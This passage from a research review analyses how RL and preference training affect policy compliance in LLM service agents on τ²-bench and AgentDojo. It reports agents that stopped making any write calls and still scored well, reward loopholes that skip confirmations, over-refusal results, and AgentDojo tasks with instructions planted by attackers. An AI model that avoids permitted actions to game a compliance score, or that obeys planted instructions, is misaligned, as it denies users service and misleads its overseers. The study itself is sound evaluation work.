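The scoring programs check more than the final database. The prompt for writing them asks for three comparisons:

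- The final database must match the correct one, apart from timestamps and differences in wording.
- The agent must have made the necessary write calls with the right identifiers and amounts.
- The agent must have followed listed policy rules, such as making no changes to basic economy tickets.

A rollout earns a reward of 1 only on a full match. The program is prompted to ignore what the agent and customer said, and only write calls count as necessary, so an agent can skip a lookup or a confirmation and still earn full reward.

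One listed rule is also narrower than the policy. It permits compensation only for Silver and Gold members, but the policy summary elsewhere in the same set of prompts also permits it for business-class passengers and customers with insurance. A program that follows the rule literally would give 0 to an agent that correctly compensated an insured regular member.

### Simulated customers, batch size and uninformative groups

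Even with good tasks, a simulated customer that ignores its instructions can spoil the conversations. Gao and colleagues found that open-weight models often did this when playing customers who have tools of their own, so they fine-tuned the customer model on generated dialogues before training the agent.

They tested this step only in the telecom domain, where customers operate a mock phone. The agent scored 85.4 percent before this training. Training with the original customer model lowered its score to 75.6 percent, and training with the fine-tuned one raised it to 95.6 percent. In airline and retail tasks the customer has no tools, so the effect there may be smaller.

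CoVe's results suggest that the simulator matters in those domains too. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro played the customer, 62.8 percent of the teacher model's airline conversations passed CoVe's checks. With a 235B Qwen3 model as the customer, only 27.2 percent did, partly because Qwen3 often ended the conversation when the agent had only asked a question. To save money, Chen and colleagues used the Qwen3 customer alone for reinforcement learning. They blame this for the drop after fine-tuning, but they did not test reinforcement learning with a better simulator.

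Larger batches can average out some of this noise. Gao and colleagues varied the batch size on airline tasks with the 30B model:

| Training | Rollouts per update | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 60.0% | 38.0% |
| 8 tasks, 32 rollouts each | 256 | 64.0% | 40.0% |
| 16 tasks, 16 rollouts each | 256 | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| 32 tasks, 16 rollouts each | 512 | 69.5% | 54.0% |
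| 8 tasks, 64 rollouts each | 512 | 70.5% | 52.0% |
| 8 tasks, 64 rollouts each, no filtering | 512 | 65.0% | 40.0% |

The total number of rollouts mattered more than how the researchers divided them between tasks. In the last row, they kept groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, which left fewer informative rollouts in the batch. That would explain why the unfiltered run of 512 rollouts performed about as well as the filtered runs of 256. Each score comes from about 200 conversations, so the 5.5-point effect of filtering amounts to 11 conversations and is fairly uncertain.

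Filtering drops the tasks that the agent always fails, including denial tasks on which every rollout breaks the rule. RTI can recover a training signal from these tasks. When every rollout in a group fails, the agent attempts the task again while the same model plays three other roles. A validator, which can see the answer key, looks for steps that would make the attempt fail. A corrector rewrites such a step in the agent's style. A verifier rejects rewrites that reveal the answer or invent tool results. If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one failed rollout, which gives the group a success to reinforce.

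With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 9.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on airline tasks and 6.1 points higher on retail tasks. The verifier appears essential, since removing it in telecom cut the score from 61.4 to 38.6 percent, close to ordinary GRPO's 36.8 percent.

RTI also adds procedural checks to training. In airline and retail tasks, its validator flags any write the agent makes without first listing the details and getting an explicit yes. Corrected rollouts should therefore contain proper confirmations, even though the final reward doesn't require them.

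The validator has no explicit rule against writes that the policy forbids. Most of its rules about the task concern actions that the answer key requires, and a denial task requires none. The validator also receives the evaluation criteria, so it may still flag a forbidden cancellation. If it doesn't, the attempt fails and the group remains uninformative.

### Why the rows don't form a ranking

A paper's own before-and-after comparison is more reliable than a comparison between papers. Even the scores for the same untrained model, Qwen3-8B, vary widely:

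| Reported by | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Trajectory2Gym | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, MUA-RL | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Simia | 16.0% | 31.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, RTI | 31.0% | 45.6% |

The 21-point range on airline tasks is as large as many of the gains from training. Test settings account for some of that range. Zhao and colleagues, for example, turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Hu and colleagues tested on 20 airline and 40 retail tasks, once each, so each airline task counts for 5 points. Most of the other airline results are averages over several attempts at 50 tasks.

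Scores for the same trained model also differ between papers. MUA-RL's 32B model scored 45.4 percent on airline tasks in its own paper and 30 percent when Hu and colleagues tested it. The retail score of Simia's fine-tuned 8B model rose between papers, from 51.9 to 62.5 percent.

The tasks and simulated customers also differ. The two 2025 papers and Gao and colleagues' study came out before the benchmark's corrected release in March 2026, which later runs could have used. Those three studies all used GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer in testing, which makes them somewhat easier to compare. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the customer model could shift retail success by 9 points.

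Some agents were tested on tasks they had trained on. MUA-RL's 32B model, which had trained on all the original airline and retail tasks, rose from 18.5 to 46.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 47.6 to 72.6 percent on the retail tasks. The τ²-bench versions are revisions of those tasks, so they were not entirely new to the model either. In telecom, which was new to the model, its score rose only from 24.8 to 28.3 percent. Hu and colleagues also trained on the 50 original airline tasks, and they label that result as a test on familiar tasks. For τ²-bench, they used the official training and test split.

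Gao and colleagues avoided this overlap by training on generated tasks. However, they plotted benchmark scores throughout training and described no separate validation set, so their reported scores may come from points in training when the model happened to score well.

Hu and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 83.0 percent on airline tasks and 81.6 on retail, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 84.0 and 79.6. The RTI paper reports 80.0 and 91.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 82.0 and 88.6 for its own 9B model, which puts that model in the same range as the commercial ones. All three commercial models have since had successors, so the gap to the current frontier may be larger. Starting models have also improved. Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-9B already scored 82.5 percent on retail tasks, more than Gao and colleagues' best trained model.

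### What a single success rate leaves unknown about compliance

None of these headline results separates denial tasks from tasks that call for a change, or forbidden writes from other failures. Yu does count violations in training with a policy checker on airline tasks.

The missing split matters most for airline tasks, 24 of which are denials by Kang and colleagues' classification. If that classification holds for these runs, and each agent attempted all 50 tasks four times, a total score is compatible with very different agents:

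| Airline result | Possible pass rate on denials | Possible pass rate on permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe, 4B, 43.0% | 0 to 90% | 0 to 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, 235B, 73.0% | 44 to 100% | 48 to 100% |
| RTI, 9B, 82.0% | 63 to 100% | 65 to 100% |

Gao and colleagues' agent could have passed every denial task but completed fewer than half of the permitted changes, or it could have completed every permitted change but failed 54 of 96 attempts at denial tasks, mostly by making forbidden writes. An airline would consider these two agents very different.

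MUA-RL and CoVe end with airline scores below the roughly 48 percent that an idle agent would get, and Simia ends barely above it. CoVe's improvement from 25 to 43 percent could come entirely from refusing more often or entirely from completing more changes.

The total score on retail tasks barely reflects how well an agent handles denials, because failing all seven denial tasks would lower it by only about 6 points.

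In both the MUA-RL run and Gao and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning improved performance more on airline tasks than on retail tasks. This doesn't show that the agents learned to refuse, even though airline tasks include many more denials, because the same pattern would appear if they had become better at finding flights or calculating payments.

Reliability scores don't settle the question either, because an agent that gives the same answer to a request every time without checking the record is as consistent as one that checks it. After training on all three domains, Gao and colleagues' largest model passed 33 of the 50 airline tasks in all four attempts and failed 10 in all four.

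A successful conversation can still contain a skipped lookup or a missing confirmation. Fine-tuning may reduce such violations, because Gao and colleagues removed conversations with serious policy violations from their examples. Reinforcement learning could then reverse part of this reduction, since their reward doesn't distinguish an agent that asks for confirmation from one that doesn't. Comparing violations in passing conversations before and after each stage would show whether this happens.

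Researchers could make that comparison without training new models. The transcripts show every write call, and the answer keys show in which tasks the agent should make none. Zhao and colleagues and CoVe's developers have also released their trained models, so outside groups could rerun the agents and count forbidden writes and wrongful denials.

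## What do agents learn when compliance verdicts select their training data?

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, a trainer can use a policy checker to choose which rollouts the agent learns from. Yu calls this Policy-Verified Self-Training. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times.
2. The checker replays every rollout and flags the calls that a gate would have blocked.
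3. Successful rollouts without a flagged call become positive examples.
4. Rollouts with a flagged call become negative examples. The software cuts each one off right after the turn that contains the first flagged call.

Training then has two stages. The first is rejection sampling, in which the model learns to imitate its own attempts that passed a filter, here the positive examples. The second is preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better of two attempts at the same task relative to the worse one.

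For the forbidden cancellation, a rollout that denies the request is a positive example. A rollout that cancels is a negative example that ends with the cancellation, so the training signal falls on that call and not on anything the agent said afterwards. The trainer doesn't have to choose λ, because only the presence of a violation matters. But a pair requires both kinds of rollout on the same task, so a task on which the agent always breaks the rule provides no pairs.

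### Results on tasks with planted instructions

Yu's main experiment uses three sets of AgentDojo tasks (banking, travel and office work) rather than customer-service tasks. In these tasks, an assistant carries out requests for its own user, but an attacker has planted instructions in the data it reads. No simulated customer argues for an exception. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each set.

Yu trained Qwen3-8B on 70 percent of the user tasks and tested it on the rest, in about 240 runs. The planted instructions were the same in training and testing. In the table, each row from the third down starts with the second row's agent and adds preference training with a different kind of negative example.

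| Negative examples | Share containing a violation | Test runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained agent | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None, rejection sampling only | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Rollouts in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
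| Rollouts with a violation, cut at a random turn | 100% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Rollouts with a violation, cut at the forbidden call | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The third row isolates the effect of preference training itself. When the negative examples contained no violation, the agent broke the rules about as often as it had before preference training. That version used 73 pairs and the full method used 113, but violations still fell to 6.2 percent when Yu cut the full method to 73 pairs. The difference must therefore come from what the negative examples contain.

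Selecting training data by whether an attack succeeded stopped attacks as well as selecting it by the checker's verdicts, but left twice as many violations. The attack label marks a rollout only if the attacker got what they wanted, while the checker marks every forbidden call.

The choice of rollout for the negative example seems to matter more than where the software cuts it. Violations dropped to 16.9 percent with random cuts, even though a random cut can fall before the forbidden call and remove it from the example. The comparable single run with a cut at the forbidden call reached 9.2 percent. On the test cases that all versions completed without a technical error, the confidence interval for this difference touches zero.

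Filtering with the checker made little difference. Rejection sampling on all successes left 30.8 percent of runs with a violation, compared with 28.8 percent when the checker first removed those with violations. Most successes were already compliant, so there was little to remove.

The same checker selected the training examples and counted violations in testing, which could make the result look better than it is. But the benchmark scores attacks independently, and successful attacks also became rare. The improvement held when Yu reworded the planted instructions (37.7 to 11.0 percent) and when a 4-billion-parameter model replaced Qwen3-8B (37.3 to 10.2 percent), though the smaller model completed fewer tasks after training, 38.0 percent instead of 48.6.

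An agent trained only on banking and travel also broke fewer rules in office work, where violations fell from 34.8 to 16.7 percent of runs. But the reduction was concentrated in two tools that office work shares with travel, one for email and one for calendar events. Forbidden file deletions, which the training tasks didn't include, rose from 3.9 to 8.3 percent of runs. This pattern would be expected if the agent had partly learned to avoid particular tools.

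### An airline agent that stopped writing

Yu also applied the method to the τ²-bench airline tasks, with 20 test tasks and three attempts at each. The agent first imitated compliant successes from the larger Gemma 4 26B. Some versions added retail conversations or the agent's own successes to this data. Preference training followed. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Passed, of 60 | Write calls | Forbidden | Compliant |
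|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (21.7%) | 192 | 170 | 22 |
| Imitation, airline | 14 (23.3%) | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Imitation, airline and retail | 21 (35.0%) | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Imitation, airline, plus the agent's own successes | 24 (40.0%) | 47 | 22 | 25 |
| The same, then preferences from the checker | 19 (31.7%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, then preferences chosen without the checker | 18 (30.0%) | 24 | 10 | 14 |

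Imitating filtered conversations worked fairly well. Forbidden writes fell by about 90%, while the number of compliant writes held steady or rose slightly. It is unclear how much of this is due to the checker, because Yu has no version that imitated unfiltered conversations. The filter had made little difference on AgentDojo.

The training data for the three imitation agents included conversations on 10 to 12 of the 20 test tasks, and both preference-trained agents started from one of those three, so only the untrained agent faced entirely new tasks. Each trained agent comes from a single training run.

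Preference training with the checker's verdicts produced an agent that made no write calls. It still passed 19 conversations, which must all have been on tasks that require no change to the database. Zhu and colleagues found the same loophole with an agent that returned an empty response.

Yu's explanation is that most negative examples ended in writes that the tasks required. Suppose a customer is entitled to a flight change and the agent makes it without asking for confirmation. The checker flags the call, and the rejected example ends with the flight change. The agent should learn to ask first, but it can satisfy the preference equally well by not changing flights.

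Only the column of write calls shows that the agent had become useless to any customer who needed a change. The usual scores would not have exposed this, because the agent broke no rules and passed one more conversation than the agent whose preferences ignored the checker. Under the reward r = u − λv, it would score higher than all five other versions for any λ above about 0.23.

### Did the AgentDojo agent learn the rule?

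The AgentDojo agent kept completing tasks, so its behavior is harder to interpret. Yu tested it in 41 matched contexts. Each is a conversation that stops just before the agent could call a guarded tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. For example, the agent might next pay either the recipient the user named or the attacker.

| Agent | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
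| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, negatives without violations | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, full method | 10 | 0 | 31 |

Both fully trained agents stopped making forbidden calls and made slightly more permitted ones, so they had not learned to avoid all guarded tools. But the larger model mostly took no action in place of its 23 forbidden calls. All ten of its permitted calls were payments or emails, and it made no hotel reservations or calendar entries, whether or not the user had asked for them. Its result is also less of a test on new material, because 13 of the 41 contexts appeared in its negative examples, while none of them appeared in the smaller model's.

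Ordinary test tasks showed similar losses. Permitted calendar calls fell from 16.7 per 100 travel runs to none after training. The two travel test tasks that require a write both need a calendar entry, and success on them fell from 64.3 percent to zero. The checker wrongly rejects the entry in one task because the user's phrase "add an event" contains none of the words it accepts as a request. Success also fell to zero on the other task, which doesn't have this error.

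Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 banking runs, but this probably overstates the harm. The earlier figure includes payments that an attacker had redirected to a familiar recipient, which the rules allow. Success on banking tasks that require a write stayed at 25 percent, and agents used two file tools that no rule covers about as often as before.

None of this showed in the average across the three task sets. Average success on tasks that require a write stayed at about 21 percent because an improvement in office work offset the collapse in travel.

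### The coverage condition

Yu proposes a coverage condition that requires the training data to include a guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations. Otherwise, preference training can't distinguish the rule from a ban on the tool.

The pool of AgentDojo training rollouts often failed this condition. Travel emails had 3 permitted uses and 120 refusals. The main payment tool had no permitted use in any compliant rollout, partly because of the wrongly refused bill payment described earlier. A checker error can thus remove the examples that would have taught the agent when to act.

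Coverage was not enough for calendar entries in travel, which had 25 permitted uses. Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that no tool had more than twice as many negative examples as permitted uses. The share of completed tasks rose to 43.9 percent, with violations at 11.0 percent, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that require a write. Coverage may not be strictly necessary either, since the agent made some permitted payments in the matched contexts despite the lack of examples. It is a plausible requirement, but these experiments only partly test it.

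Coverage might not suffice, partly because every negative example in Yu's method contains a violation. Wrongful denials never appear as negative examples, so preference training never directly discourages them.

Earlier research on preference optimization suggests another possible reason. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can lower the probability of the preferred response, as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. The risk is greatest when the two responses are similar. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" more likely. Two service conversations might contain the same flight change and differ only in whether the customer confirmed it, so discouraging the change in one could discourage it in both. Yu did not test for this effect. The method includes a term that reinforces the preferred example,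 but Razin and colleagues found that removing overly similar pairs worked better than adding such a term.

A trainer can address the missing penalty for wrongful denials by adding preference pairs that favor acting. Liu (2026) did this in *ToolRLA* for an assistant used by financial advisers. Preference training on 2,038 pairs labeled by compliance officers had caused excessive refusals in 8 percent of cases. Liu added about 300 pairs that favored a helpful answer over an overcautious one, and raised the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. Excessive refusals fell to 1.5 percent, though the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

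The added examples should closely resemble the forbidden ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained chat models to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. One model trained with about 22,000 general harmless examples refused 96 percent of ordinary math problems. When it was trained instead with 248 examples made by removing the harmful part of the refused requests, it refused 1 percent. But harmful requests then succeeded 8.0 percent of the time on one test, instead of 1.4 percent. For an airline agent, the paired tasks described earlier could supply such examples.

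A trainer can also keep the situation fixed and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) trains an image filter on 1,908 groups, each pairing an image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. The aim is to make the model read the policy instead of memorizing an answer. A service agent could similarly practice the same cancellation under two airlines' rules, which might also prepare it for a change in its operator's policy.

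Selection can also favor inaction among the positive examples. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) has an agent correct its own failures, and warns that ranking the corrections by safety alone can select plain refusals. It first discards corrections that are no longer useful or that refuse too broadly, then compares the rest. In a simulation graded on final state, a trainer would need to apply that filter to tasks that require a write, because a refusal counts as a success on the others.

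### How to tell compliance from avoidance

Trainers can make most of the necessary measurements from transcripts they already have. They should make each measurement before and after training, and separately for each guarded tool where there is enough data.

| Measurement | Sign of avoidance |
|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden writes per 100 conversations | Both fall |
| Success on tasks that require a write | Falls, even if total success rises |
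| Score of an idle agent on the same tasks | The trained agent does little better |
| Next call in matched contexts | The agent makes neither call |
| Allowed and forbidden versions of one task | The agent passes only the forbidden version |
| Wrongful denials on tasks the starting agent could complete | They become more common |

The violation rate does not distinguish an agent that makes no writes from one that handles every request correctly. For an agent that makes no writes, the rate is undefined as a share of writes and zero as a share of conversations.

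Even capable models can avoid unsafe actions but fail to complete most authorized tasks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 families of tasks, each including an authorized request that looks risky and an unauthorized one that looks routine. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5 percent of the unauthorized tasks but completed only 28.7 percent of the authorized ones.

An agent could also have a low completion rate because it lacks the skill. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The standard version completed 37.1 percent of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2 percent, so the standard version's failures probably come mostly from caution. The uncensored version was less safe on the unauthorized tasks, scoring 66.4 percent compared with 97.4 percent for the standard version. A 3-billion-parameter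 model completed only 4.6 percent of the authorized tasks and scored 2.6 percent for handling tasks correctly across the whole benchmark. Its 78.7 percent safety score is therefore weak evidence that it recognized what was forbidden.

Results for the two versions of each task should also be reported separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied on AgentAbstain's pairs, but Gemini acted correctly in 90.5 percent of the allowed versions and held back in 65.4 percent of the others, while Opus scored 76.5 and 79.0 percent. Liu and colleagues also calculate how often a model holds back correctly on tasks whose allowed version it completed. Gemini did so 65.7 percent of the time and Opus 77.6 percent. An agent can't raise this figure by refusing tasks it couldn't complete anyway.
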